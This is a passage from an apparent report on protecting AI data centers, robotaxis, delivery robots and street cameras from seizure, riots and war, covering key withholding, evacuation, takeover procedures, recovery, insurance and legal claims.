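Staff may have to destroy hardware by hand if the automatic measures fail. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and the damaged plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The 24 crew members had about 55 minutes between the collision and leaving the plane, including 26 minutes on the ground. That July, a joint review by the US Navy and the National Security Agency concluded that the crew had had enough time to throw all the sensitive material out of the aircraft. The review became public through documents leaked by Edward Snowden, according to The Intercept's *Snowden documents reveal scope of secrets exposed to China* (2017).

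The crew threw most of the cryptographic keys and some of the computers out of the plane, but the US Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* describes a chaotic effort. Only one person had ever practiced in-flight destruction in a drill, and eight had received no training in it. The plane carried no shredder, so the crew used a blunt fire axe. They smashed screens and controls, but the processors behind them survived.

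The two most sensitive computers stayed on the plane. Someone threw one to the floor, but when investigators repeated this in a laboratory, it didn't damage the hard drive. Another crew member packed the second away undamaged, expecting the plane to ditch in the sea. When China returned the computers, their drives were shattered, and the reviewers believed that Chinese specialists had copied them first. The crew also destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists and cut off their own radio contact. The commander assumed the job was finished, and nobody searched the cabin before leaving.

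A separate, partly censored report found no fault with the crew but recommended regular destruction drills, according to CBS News. The joint review was more critical of how the crew had protected secrets, but it named poor training as the main cause and criticized the commands that had sent them out unprepared.

The review found little damage to American codes because their designers had assumed that an enemy would sometimes capture the equipment. Operators normally changed the keys every day, and within 15 hours of the landing they had replaced all but one of the keys at risk. The intelligence equipment had no such protection because planners had assumed that crews would destroy it in time. The reviewers recommended encrypting disks and making them quick to overwrite, because crews can't always destroy equipment.

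An AI company should plan the same way. Even if each of the site's 1,152 compute trays had only one drive, and a technician could remove and destroy a drive in two minutes, two technicians would destroy only 55 drives in 55 minutes. Blocking one key abroad protects every drive. The site needs a short list of whatever must still be destroyed by hand, such as a printed recovery key, along with the right tools and a drill at least every few months. One person should direct the work without doing any of it, and then check the room. The list should also name what to leave until last, particularly the link to headquarters.

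### The case against a remote off switch

A license system gives an attacker a way to stop the machines without going near the site. Someone who takes over the renewal server or knocks it offline can block every renewal. If one manufacturer ran renewals for all its customers, a single intrusion could stop a large share of the world's AI compute. If each owner ran its own servers, the damage would be confined to one company. A week-long license also gives the owner a week to repair the servers. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring several named parties to approve any change to the rules on the chip. They also suggest having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each action, though they warn that one compromised processor might be used for sabotage.

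Host states have reason to distrust the switch even if nobody steals it, because a foreign company or its government would control it. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and letting outsiders check it for hidden controls. Those checks could show what the switch does, but not who would order its use in a dispute. The owner could exempt the host state's own chips from licensing, or drop licenses altogether and rely on withholding keys, which protects the model and leaves the host with working machines.

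The third objection is that enclosures can go off by accident, which matters most when they destroy the chip. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, the invented site would lose about five accelerators, worth roughly $345,000 at the quoted prices. At one in 100, the loss would be about $3.5 million a year. A nearby missile strike might set off many enclosures at once, destroying chips that the blast had spared. An enclosure that only erases its keys avoids most of this loss, because the owner can inspect the chip and load new keys. But a captor would also get a working chip, and only a license could keep him from using it.

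## When the site cannot be held

Holding keys abroad can keep a model from a captor, but it doesn't evacuate staff or restore service to customers. An owner who may lose a site can keep running, shut down, move the work, move the machines, or hand over the site. The table gives the event that should trigger each choice. Its figures are for the invented 20-megawatt site near the capital, where an idle hour costs about $9,000.

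| Choice | Trigger | Time it takes | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | Trouble should pass within days, and the halls can run locked | None | Nothing, unless the forecast is wrong |
| Shut down | Intruders are close, cooling is failing, or the last crew is leaving secret weights behind | Minutes | Work since the last checkpoint, then $9,000 an hour |
| Move the work | Police withdraw, fuel can't get through, or a similar site nearby comes under attack | Hours to days with reserved machines, otherwise weeks | The cost of the reserve |
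| Move the machines | The site looks lost for months, but the roads and border are still open | Weeks | Idle time and damage on the way |
| Hand over | Armed people or officials are inside, and refusing would endanger staff | None | The building and the chips |

The staff come first, and evacuating them is a separate decision from stopping the machines. Locked halls can run for days under remote control, so staff can leave at an early sign of trouble, such as one of the two roads out closing or a third of the shift failing to get in. If the trip out takes two hours and the last riot closed the roads within six, the bus has to leave within the first four.

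Stopping the machines costs more, about $650,000 for a three-day shutdown at the invented site. If losing the weights would cost the owner $1 billion, an illustrative figure, the shutdown is worth it once the chance that a captor would extract them from running machines exceeds about 1 in 1,500. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so the owner can leave those machines running in an empty building.

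### Deciding without headquarters

The shift leader needs written authority to evacuate and to stop the machines without asking anyone. Two named deputies need the same authority in case the leader is hurt or absent. Headquarters may order people to leave but never to stay, because a manager abroad can't see conditions at the site or on the road out.

Headquarters needs its own rule for when the site goes silent. If the site misses two check-ins, 15 minutes apart, staff abroad should block its keys and start the work elsewhere. A false alarm does little harm, because machines that already have the key keep running until their approval expires.

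Recovery can't depend on people at the site either. The hosting company ITLDC gave up a Kyiv location after a Russian strike on September 23, 2026. In *UA2.IEV*, it says a company should decide beforehand who can restore the service if the usual administrator is unavailable. An AI company needs someone in another country who has the credentials and has practiced a full restore, and someone else to answer customers. Cityhost, another host hit that day, asked customers not to call or write because its whole staff was busy with the recovery, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian web host Cityhost reports outages after Kyiv data center attack* (2026).

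### Moving the work

MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center in the same attack, but it had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which limited the damage to about one customer in 20. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that the reserved capacity had in effect doubled the company's available computing.

The figure is probably low more because most of the work was already outside Ukraine than because of a quick switch on the day. Right after the strike, Olshansky said that about 95% of MiroHost's clients worked outside Ukraine and that their services were running normally, according to Ekonomichna Pravda. Delo.ua's *Россия уничтожила украинский дата-центр с мощностями MiroHost* cites the same interview but gives 90%. Olshansky could not say when the Ukrainian part would return.

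Companies that moved work after the strike took longer. Cityhost tried to bring up its backups on hardware abroad and gave no date for finishing. ITLDC kept fast copies in the same building and slower copies in separate storage. It could not use the fast copies once the building was unsafe, so it restored from the slower ones, recovering about 70% of its current virtual servers by September 25 and all of them by September 28. (A virtual server is a software imitation of a computer, so a company can recreate it on other hardware.) Fewer than 5% of the affected virtual servers ran on an older system, and engineers had to convert those one by one. Customers who rented a physical server got a different one in another country.

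Ukraine's government prepared in a similar way. Digital minister Oksana Ferchuk said in UA.NEWS's *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged* that many Kyiv data centers have stopped working, but state services keep running from copies held abroad and in underground data centers. She was describing her own ministry's work and gave no figures for outages.

Reserve capacity has to be in place before an attack because many customers need it at once afterwards. When Yandex told its cloud customers to leave the Sasovo zone, the outage was also restricting the creation of new virtual machines and databases, The Insider reported. Customers who already had machines running in a second zone had a clear advantage. Russia's digital minister said Yandex had switched its key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance, and that the ministry had helped it find more, according to ServerNews. Even so, Yandex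 could not announce that access to all its services was back until about three weeks after the first strike, Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* reports. Its engineers were still restoring some functions then.

Few AI companies could afford to double their hardware as MiroHost did. At the invented site, that would mean buying another $385 million of racks. A cheaper reserve is a second site that normally trains models but can pause training to answer queries. Yandex's software already switches some servers from answering queries to training each evening, when queries fall to about a tenth of their daytime level, according to CNews. For this to work in an emergency, the second site must already hold the encrypted weights, and the key server must already list that site's machines.

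### What a checkpoint saves

Training is harder to move than answering queries because thousands of accelerators work on one model and exchange results many times a minute. Links between cities carry far less data than the copper and fiber inside a hall. Companies with very fast private lines have trained one model across several data centers, but if the run needs all of them, an attack that disables any one stops it.

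The practical way to protect a training run is to send checkpoints abroad. Training software commonly stores each weight along with two running averages that guide its next adjustment. At four bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights has a 12-terabyte checkpoint, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. If the site sends one every four hours, the newest complete copy abroad is never more than 6 hours and 40 minutes old, so losing the site destroys at most $60,000 of computing time.

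This conflicts with a strict limit on outgoing data. At one megabyte per second, the same checkpoint would take 139 days to send. The site therefore needs either a separate encrypted channel to a single destination or a courier with encrypted disks, though the courier may not get through a roadblock.

To continue the run from a checkpoint, engineers also need the training code, the data, a record of which data the model has already seen, and compatible software versions. They should copy these abroad too, and test a restart before they need one. The backup site needs chips as well. With 16 racks instead of 64, the rest of the training takes at least four times as long.

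### Moving the machines

The invented site has 64 racks of accelerators, which together weigh about 115 tonnes, and would need about 96 more racks for storage, networking and other processors. If a crew takes six hours to drain, disconnect and load one rack, four crews working around the clock would need four days for the accelerators alone. The new building must have 20 megawatts of power and the right liquid cooling, and technicians then have to reconnect and test thousands of cables.

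In a hurry, staff could take only the compute trays, which would fit racks of the same model elsewhere. If the two technicians who stay during a protest need ten minutes per tray, they could remove 12 trays, worth about $3.6 million or 1% of the total, in two hours. They would then have to drive them through a riot, which isn't worth the risk. An owner who wants to save the machines has to start while the city is calm and accept weeks of idle time based on a forecast that may be wrong.

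Yandex says it moved its three supercomputers intact after the October strikes. On October 26, 2026, it said it was setting them up at separate new sites, according to the news agency Prime. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov had been at Sasovo, and Galushkin at Vladimir.

Earlier reports neither confirm nor contradict this. On the evening of the Sasovo strike, Yandex could not say whether the damaged equipment was recoverable, and the condition of the two supercomputers was unknown. The machines may have stood in the part of the building that looks undamaged in satellite images. Later accounts of the move rely on the company's own statements, and none describes an outside inspection. The statement also leaves out when the machines left, where they went and when they will restart. The best evidence would be a new result on Linpack, the speed test behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. Chervonenkis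 scored 21.53 petaflops in 2021, and a similar score at its new site would show that most of the hardware survived.

The claim is plausible partly because the machines are old and fairly small, which makes them far easier to move than a modern training cluster. They use NVIDIA A100 chips and work independently, so Yandex didn't have to keep them together. In 2021 a computer scientist at the Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that Chervonenkis, the largest, might have cost $7 million to $10 million, according to Vedomosti. That is the quoted price of one or two Vera Rubin racks.

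### Soldiers in the control room

Armed forces have taken over telecom sites in at least two recent conflicts, and what they demanded is the best available guide to what might happen at an AI data center.

Soldiers with rifles and wire cutters raided data centers in several cities during Myanmar's coup of February 1, 2021. They ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and they also cut wires without knowing what they were cutting, according to The Japan Times (2021), which cites an eyewitness and a person briefed on the events. A source quoted by Taipei Times (2021) said that employees at one data center resisted, and that the soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors. Most service was back within hours. The army then shut down the internet nightly and secretly ordered telecom companies to block activists' phone numbers.

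Later orders could be given in writing. When the communications ministry told mobile operators to close their data networks, the Norwegian company Telenor complied, citing local law and the safety of its employees, according to *Myanmar*, a statement written the same day. A company with staff in the country had little choice, because refusing would have put them in danger and the army had already shown that it could cut the wires itself.

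After occupying the Ukrainian city of Kherson in March 2022, Russian forces wanted its networks to keep running under their control. Soldiers went from one internet provider to the next and "put guns to their head," according to Maxim Smelyanets, a provider's owner quoted by Editor & Publisher. He was based in Kyiv, so he may not have seen it himself. Ukraine's communications agency said Russia's National Guard had seized the office of the provider Status to make its staff connect to the Crimean network, and was threatening to take all its equipment, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022). Russia had not commented at the time.

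Outside measurements confirm the rerouting but not the threats. Service in Kherson failed at 16:12 UTC on April 30. SkyNet, a local provider, came back 23 hours and 50 minutes later through a different route, according to Kentik, a company that monitors networks. *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine*, from the network company Cloudflare, shows that SkyNet's traffic had run through Ukrainian providers and now passed through Miranda Media, a Russian-controlled company in Crimea, and Russia's Rostelecom. Networks including SkyNet and Status lost service again on May 30 and returned through Miranda over the next few days, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

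Some providers destroyed or disconnected their equipment so that the Russians couldn't use it. Others cooperated, partly to leave people with some connection. The Kyiv Independent reports that SkyNet's chief executive, Dmytro Gudz, accepted the Russian connection to stay in business. Both choices were risky, because an occupier may punish sabotage and the provider's own government may later treat cooperation as collaboration. Ukraine's communications agency advised staff not to risk their lives or their families' lives. An AI company can spare its staff this choice by disabling the equipment from abroad.

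SkyNet's arrangement didn't last either. An operator that keeps running for an occupier can't control how the occupier leaves. Andreikovets reports in *The Internet has almost completely disappeared in Kherson* that the networks routed through Miranda went down in October, as Ukrainian troops advanced and the occupation authorities told residents to leave.

### The first hour of a takeover

1. The shift leader sends the takeover signal, which should be one button or one word, and tells everyone to leave or go to the refuge. Nobody stays behind to finish a task.
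2. If the intruders haven't reached the hall, the leader cuts power to the racks. Once they are inside, staff shouldn't touch the switch, since soldiers could take it for sabotage.
3. Headquarters blocks the site's keys, stops renewing its licenses, and cancels the accounts of everyone on shift. Staff can then say truthfully that they can't unlock anything.
4. One employee speaks for the group, keeps both hands visible, obeys orders and points out the high-voltage equipment. A printed notice in the local language should explain that the keys are in another country.
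5. If the intruders want the service off, the spokesperson shows them the marked switch. Soldiers who can see a service stop have less reason to start cutting cables.
6. Headquarters moves the work, calls the families, and contacts the host government and the embassies of foreign staff. If captors detain anyone, it also contacts the International Committee of the Red Cross, which traces missing and detained civilians.
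7. From then on, headquarters treats every message from the site as the captor's, even if a familiar voice gives it.

The captor may keep the staff working for days. The company should promise in advance that nobody will lose their job or wages for keeping the cooling and electrical systems safe under the captor's orders. Headquarters shouldn't publish the staff's names, or praise their resistance while they are still inside.

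### Going back

An owner may have to wait to enter a damaged site even when its own side controls the area. Russian strikes hit the Kyiv data center of the network company Cosmonova on September 25 and 26, 2026, and the authorities then partly restricted access, even for the company's staff, according to Mediasat's *Cosmonova loses its Kyiv data center for good* (2026). Meanwhile, the company restored its services from remote backups. Recovery plans should therefore assume that nobody can retrieve disks from the damaged building.

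After a takeover, the return should follow a fixed order:

1. Bomb-disposal experts, firefighters and an electrician check the building. Everything stays off.
2. Staff photograph each room before moving anything, because the insurer and any later court will want to see it as the captor left it.
3. Technicians disconnect the site from the company's other networks. A link that someone left open could take an intruder straight to headquarters.
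4. Staff do the same inventory as after any visit by strangers, but check it against a list kept abroad and include spares and network equipment.
5. A team searches for additions. It looks at the management network, the power strips, the spaces under the floor and the backs of the racks, and compares cables with photographs from before the takeover. A radio sweep can find a transmitter, but only while it is sending.
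6. Headquarters replaces every key, password, badge and certificate that the site held or used, including those that open other sites. A captor may have watched people type.
7. Engineers reload the firmware on an isolated network and test the machines there.

The hardest decision is what to scrap. It depends on who held the site as well as on the state of each machine.

| Condition of a tray | Looters for an afternoon | A capable state for weeks |
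|---|---|---|
| Off throughout, seal intact | Reload firmware, return to normal work | Open-weight models only |
| On during the takeover, seal intact | Erase, reload, open and examine | Open-weight models only |
| Opened, or seal broken | Examine; scrap if in doubt | Scrap |
| Wet, burned or badly shaken | Manufacturer's test, or scrap | Scrap |

The last column is strict because inspection can't rule out a few altered trays. If the captor tampered with 5 of the 1,152 trays, opening 100 at random would have only a 37% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that to 95% would mean opening about 520 trays, which would take one pair of technicians 13 weeks at an hour per tray. The technicians would also have to recognize the alteration. A tray is worth $300,000, so if the weights are worth $1 billion, using a doubtful tray to run them again makes sense only if it adds less than a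 0.03% chance of theft. No inspection can show that the added risk is that low after a state has had weeks alone with the hardware.

Moving doubtful trays to open-weight work keeps most of their value. An owner who sells them should tell the buyer where they have been.

Sometimes an operator has to give up a site because of the building itself. ITLDC decided after an inspection that reopening its Kyiv location would be neither practical nor safe, and began planning a new one in the European Union. It had other locations, so it could start moving customers without waiting for repairs.

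### What insurance leaves out

Ordinary property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war, and terrorism insurance doesn't cover it either. A luxury hotel in Dubai that caught fire early in the 2026 war was insured against terrorism and sabotage but lacked the political-violence policy that explicitly covers war, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. Many Gulf businesses had dropped war cover in earlier years to save money. By the war's second month it typically cost 6 to 8% of a property's value, against well under 1% in peacetime, so an owner who expects trouble has to buy before the price rises. For the invented site, with a $200 million building and $385 million of racks, the wartime price would be $35 million to $47 million.

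Russian insurers have limited their cover too. Vedomosti reports that a data-center policy that includes terrorism lasts at most six months and, under the state reinsurer RNPK's terms in force since August 2026, pays no more than 10 billion rubles and nothing for lost business. A conventional data center costs 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt to build, according to an estimate in UA.NEWS's *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*. The limit would therefore pay for about 8 megawatts, compared with the 63 megawatts Yandex's Kaluga site was designed for.

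Insurance and brokerage sources told Vedomosti that Yandex's terrorism cover had expired shortly before the strikes and that the company had not renewed it in time. Yandex called this untrue and said its policies include terrorist attacks, according to Interfax, but it wouldn't give their terms, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even valid cover would have repaid only part of the loss.

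Whether insurance pays can also depend on how an attack is classified. In Russia, insurers usually cover drone attacks by adding "terrorism" and "sabotage" to a property policy. If the police open a case for deliberate destruction of property, or no case at all, the insurer may refuse to pay, as Kommersant explained in 2025. Elsewhere, a riot that becomes a coup raises the same problem. The owner should ask for one policy that names riot, sabotage, terrorism, coup, civil war and invasion, so that it doesn't need to prove which one happened.

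Very large sites can also be worth more than insurers will cover. *Data centres are straining the insurance market* (Hindustan Times) reports that the biggest insurance packages typically cover up to $8.5 billion on projects worth as much as $25 billion. According to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026), up to half of a hyperscale campus can be uninsured. Some policies also start paying for interruption only after 12 or 24 hours. At the invented site, 24 hours would cost $216,000, which is small compared with the other gaps.

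Owners should agree in writing with the insurer whether the policy pays when the building stands but the authorities won't let staff in, as partly happened to Cosmonova. They should also agree whether a precautionary shutdown counts as an interruption, and whether the insurer will pay for chips that the owner's own tamper response destroyed.

Customers bear some of the loss too. According to iXBT, the events that free Yandex from liability now include drone strikes, compulsory evacuation and government acts that make its service impossible. Yandex says the change only clarifies existing terms. A customer who wants compensation for an evacuated site has to negotiate it or buy insurance.

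### Claims after a seizure

If a government takes the site, the owner can sue in the local courts, use the arbitration clause in its contract, or bring a claim under an investment treaty. These treaties usually forbid states to expropriate foreign investors without a public purpose, fair procedure and compensation, and let investors take the state to international arbitrators. Most also cover measures with the same effect as expropriation. An owner who keeps legal title under "temporary management" could argue that losing control without an end date is such a measure, though arbitrators would look closely at how long it lasted.

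The company's home country must have an investment treaty with the country where the site is. The United States has one with Bahrain, for example, but not with the UAE. Some companies invest through a subsidiary in a third country that does have a treaty with the host, but they have to set this up early. In 2015 arbitrators dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia because the company had restructured to gain a treaty's protection when the dispute was already foreseeable.

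An owner who wins compensation for seized accelerators may never collect it, and the accelerators will be obsolete by the time any money arrives. In 2023 a tribunal in The Hague awarded Ukraine's state energy company, Naftogaz, $5 billion for property that Russia had taken in Crimea in 2014. Russia did not pay, so Naftogaz has had to look for Russian state property in countries whose courts will let it collect. Courts in most countries must enforce such awards, but they usually cannot seize embassies or other property that serves a state's public functions.

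An armed group is not bound by investment treaties, but the host state may still owe compensation if it failed to take reasonable care to protect the site. In 1990 arbitrators ordered Sri Lanka to pay a Hong Kong company $460,000 for a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation against rebels, because the government had not taken proper precautions. The company had asked for about $8 million.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an occupying army to confiscate private property, but let it seize privately owned equipment for transmitting news. It must return the equipment and settle compensation when peace comes. An occupier could plausibly apply this rule to a site's network gear. Its claim to the accelerators would be weaker, since they compute rather than transmit, but no court seems to have ruled on the question.

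Insurance against expropriation usually pays out sooner than any of these claims. The World Bank's insurance arm, MIGA, and some private insurers sell it. After paying, the insurer normally takes over the owner's claim, and a government may be less willing to ignore the World Bank than to ignore a single company. The owner has to buy the policy before the dispute starts and keep dated proof of what was in the building, stored abroad.

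## Guarding vehicles, robots and field equipment

Many AI systems work outside guarded buildings. They include robotaxis, delivery robots, street cameras, drones, and small servers in trucks or field offices. An owner may have hundreds of them spread over a city, all unattended. Guarding one spot around the clock takes 5.25 people, so even at $8,000 a year per guard, protecting a street camera worth about $3,000 would cost $42,000 a year. The owner will therefore lose some units, and should limit both the cost of replacing them and what a thief could extract from them.

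### Robotaxis in a crowd

On June 8, 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people burned five Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo declined to estimate the damage and that it's unclear whether the protesters had singled out its cars. KTLA (2025) calculated a loss of $750,000 to $1 million, based on analysts' estimates that each car cost $150,000 to $200,000. The batteries burned at more than 1,000 °C, which left nothing to salvage, and gave off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025).

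Waymo told 404 Media (2025) that it had responded by blocking its cars from entering downtown Los Angeles while service continued elsewhere in the city. It also suspended service in part of San Francisco, according to SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations* (2025). KTLA reports that investigators were looking into whether protesters had ordered the cars through the app to burn them. If they had, closing the area would have stopped them from summoning more there.

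Unlike a data center, a robotaxi can leave a riot, and leaving costs little. Suppose a robotaxi costs $175,000 and earns an illustrative $25 an hour. Keeping it away for a day loses $600, which is worthwhile if the chance of losing the car that day by staying is above about 1 in 290. The danger to passengers is a reason to leave even when the risk to the car is lower.

The attacks reported since then have mostly been smaller. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo car for six minutes with three passengers inside. The car would not move while he stood close to it, and Waymo's support staff told the passengers that there was no way to override this (SFist, *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked*, 2026). In July a man climbed onto a Waymo car at a busy Los Angeles intersection, smashed the windshield and tore out parts before police arrested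 him.

In Denver, police link one man to at least 30 attacks on Waymo cars since the company began service there in September 2026. He boxed cars in with traffic cones and threw eggs at them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Each car had to leave service for cleaning, at a total cost of about $2,000. Prosecutors first said no crime had occurred because the eggs did no lasting damage, but they have since begun collecting evidence of damage. Operators should keep cleaning bills and records of lost hours, because police may have nothing to act on without them.

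It is better to keep cars stopping for anyone nearby, and to get them out before a crowd forms, because a car that pushes through people could kill somebody. The cautious rule does make cars easy to hold in place. If a car gets stuck with passengers inside, the operator should call the police at once, without waiting for the passengers to ask. Staying locked in may be safer than it feels. Five people on e-bikes surrounded another rider's car in Los Angeles, and he told The New York Times he felt safer than with a human driver, who might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his phone.

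The remote staff who help stuck cars may be out of reach when unrest or a power cut overloads the network. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars that couldn't reach a human helper stopped and blocked traffic. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that on July 4, 2026, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo sent a roadside team to clear its cars from the area. A vehicle for an unstable city needs a default action it can take without a connection when no one responds, such as parking at the nearest safe curb.

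### Delivery robots and street cameras

About 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States, mostly without incident, according to an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). In 2026 people kicked them, tipped them over and beat them in cities including Los Angeles, Miami and Sacramento. Nobody has a reliable count of the attacks, partly because operators seldom report them. The chief executive of Serve Robotics, which has about 2,000 robots, says calls to the police are "very rare". Several companies rely on remote supervisors, but a fallen robot needs a passer-by to set it upright. Serve took in $2.7 million last year and lost more than $100 million, so it could hardly pay for escorts.

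Better figures exist for street cameras, because cities own or rent them and keep records. Flock Safety, which supplies police with cameras that read license plates, says it has 120,000 cameras across the country (Brown, 2026, *Flock cameras are getting mobbed*). People have sawn them down, shot them and rammed them with cars. NPR reviewed local news and found vandalism in at least 36 states (WYSO, 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*). Houston's police had 74 cameras vandalized by August 28, 2026, almost half of them in the previous month (ABC13, 2026, *Houston sees spike in Flock camera vandalism*). In Dallas, vandals had hit 25 of about 670 cameras since March (FOX 4, 2026, *Flock camera damaged in North Oak Cliff*), which works out to roughly 0.7% a month.

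Estimates of the cost of replacing a camera vary widely. Flock charges $350 to $800, depending on the damage, while police in Rutherfordton, North Carolina, gave a price of $3,500, according to WSOC-TV's *Flock cameras vandalized in Carolinas; replacement cost $3,500 each* (2026). Eight cameras stolen in one Minnesota town came to $24,000, or $3,000 each. At these prices, Houston's 74 would cost between about $26,000 and $259,000.

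Losing customers costs Flock more. Houston has paid the company about $4.6 million since 2022, or around $1 million a year. From January to August 2026, 149 cities and counties canceled or rejected contracts or switched cameras off, more than half of them in August, according to Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*. Some had found that police used the data to stalk former partners or shared it with immigration authorities, and at least one town left over the price, problems that stronger poles would not have solved.

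### What captured equipment gives away

Armies have long designed some equipment on the assumption that the enemy will capture it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, so its secrecy had to depend on a key that its users could easily change. A captured radio built this way is useful only until the next change of key, if its owner knows it is missing. The same principle limited the damage when the American EP-3 landed on Hainan.

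The American military did not apply the principle consistently to the handheld devices its troops used to record fingerprints, irises and faces in Afghanistan. The Intercept reported that the Taliban seized some of them when they took over the country in August 2021. No public account shows how much data the Taliban could read, but in December 2022 researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, announced what they had found on six such devices bought on eBay. The storage was unencrypted, and the researchers got in with a documented default password. One device, which cost $68, held names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq, according to The New York Times.

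Some of the people recorded had apparently worked with American forces, which could get them killed if someone hostile to them bought the device. Blocking a lost device from the network would not have protected them, because the records were stored on it. Troops needed some records for places without a connection, but they could have loaded a short list before each patrol and erased it afterwards. The researchers got these six devices through an online marketplace, so an owner has to plan for careless disposal as well as capture.

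Enemies can recover AI hardware from attack drones, since the owner doesn't expect the drones back and some come down without exploding. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone called the V2U carried a Chinese minicomputer built around NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small module for running AI models outside data centers. It said the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Ukraine wants tighter export controls, which gave it a reason to stress the foreign parts. An enemy would learn little from the module, since it is an ordinary commercial product. The stored pictures could show where the drone was meant to fly, and its recognition software could show what it was meant to find.

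### What to put on a unit

A unit that must work without a connection has to carry its own model. The owner should choose one whose theft it could tolerate, such as an open-weight model or a small one trained for a single job. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 7 gigabytes at one byte per weight and fits on a modest field server. Larger models can stay in a data center and answer harder questions when the network is up. Someone who captures the unit and copies the small model can test it for as long as they like to find out what it misses, so the owner should replace the model from time to time.

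Records should be treated the same way. A camera can send each image to headquarters, wait for confirmation and delete its own copy, so that a thief who cuts the camera down gets only what is still stored on it. Shortening central storage addresses a different risk. According to Landes, in *Flock Surveillance Cameras Cut Down in Texas*, Flock cut the storage period it recommends from 30 days to seven in August 2026. Flock's cameras upload their data to a central database, so the shorter period limits what a dishonest officer can look up there.

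Anything the unit stores should be encrypted with a key unique to that unit. Headquarters should release the key only after checking the unit, as it would for a server in a data center. To lock, the unit erases the key from its memory. The trigger for locking has to suit the machine. A camera on a pole should not tilt, so a tilt can lock it. The same trigger would lock a delivery robot every time somebody knocked it over, so the robot should lock when its case is opened or it is in an unexpected location. In a vehicle, only the data should lock, because passengers must always be able to open the doors.

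### Two hundred units, six losses a month

An owner who keeps 200 units in the field by replacing each lost one would lose six a month at a monthly loss rate of 3%. That rate is about four times the rate of damage in Dallas, so the example represents a considerably worse place. Each unit uses a key to exchange messages with headquarters. The owner can give all 200 units the same key or give each its own, and can cut off a lost unit an hour or a day after its capture.

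The exposure is the number of units whose messages the captor can read or forge, multiplied by the hours until the cutoff:

Exposure per month = losses × units that share the key × hours until cutoff

| | Cutoff after one hour | Cutoff after one day |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 6 × 200 × 1 = 1,200 unit-hours | 6 × 200 × 24 = 28,800 unit-hours |
| Separate keys | 6 × 1 × 1 = 6 unit-hours | 6 × 1 × 24 = 144 unit-hours |

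The fleet works 144,000 unit-hours in a 30-day month. With a shared key and a one-day cutoff, a captor could listen to the whole fleet for a fifth of that month. Separate keys with the slow cutoff expose an eighth as many unit-hours as a shared key with the one-day cutoff, so separate keys are the better choice for an owner who can make only one improvement.

The table makes the shared key look better than it is, because cutting off one unit means changing the key on all the others. Units out of contact would miss the change, and the owner would have to shut them out or leave the old key working. A captor who had recorded the fleet's earlier messages might also be able to decode them, unless the system uses a new temporary key for each connection.

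False alarms make the difference even larger. Headquarters usually learns of a capture because a unit goes silent, but units also go silent in tunnels and power cuts. If each unit loses contact for more than an hour twice a month, an automatic one-hour cutoff would react to 400 harmless silences a month as well as the six captures. With a shared key, the owner would have to change every unit's key about every 1.8 hours, which isn't practical. With separate keys, the one-hour cutoff is workable because headquarters suspends one unit at a time and restores it once it reports from the right place with its case unopened.

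Neither choice protects the records on a lost unit from a captor who gets past the lock. If each unit stores 30 days of records, losing six units a month exposes 180 days of records. Storing only one day on each unit reduces that to six days.

Losing 72 units a year would cost $216,000 in hardware if they were cameras at $3,000 each, but $12.6 million if they were robotaxis at $175,000 each. An owner might accept losing 3% of its cameras a month, but would have to withdraw robotaxis long before losses reached that rate.

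### Escorts and abandoned units

An escort makes sense for only a few units. Suppose two guards and a car cost $150 a day and halve a 1% daily risk of losing the unit. The escort pays for itself if the unit is worth more than $30,000, as a truck with a server rack could be, but not a camera or a delivery robot. Guards can also draw attention to the cargo, and under the rules on force they may not shoot to save it. If a unit needs an escort because of the data on it, removing the data is usually cheaper.

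Staff need permission in advance to abandon a unit. They should leave it if recovering it would mean entering a crowd, approaching a burning battery or struggling with whoever has it. Headquarters then cancels its key, records its last known position and reports the loss to the police. After its cars were burned in Los Angeles, Waymo waited for law enforcement to tell it when it could collect the wrecks.

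Owners should treat a recovered unit with the same suspicion as a server tray that strangers have handled. A few hours of an engineer's time to inspect a $3,000 camera could cost much of the price of a new one, so the owner should scrap the camera and destroy its storage. A robotaxi is worth inspecting, but the owner should replace its computers before it carries passengers again.
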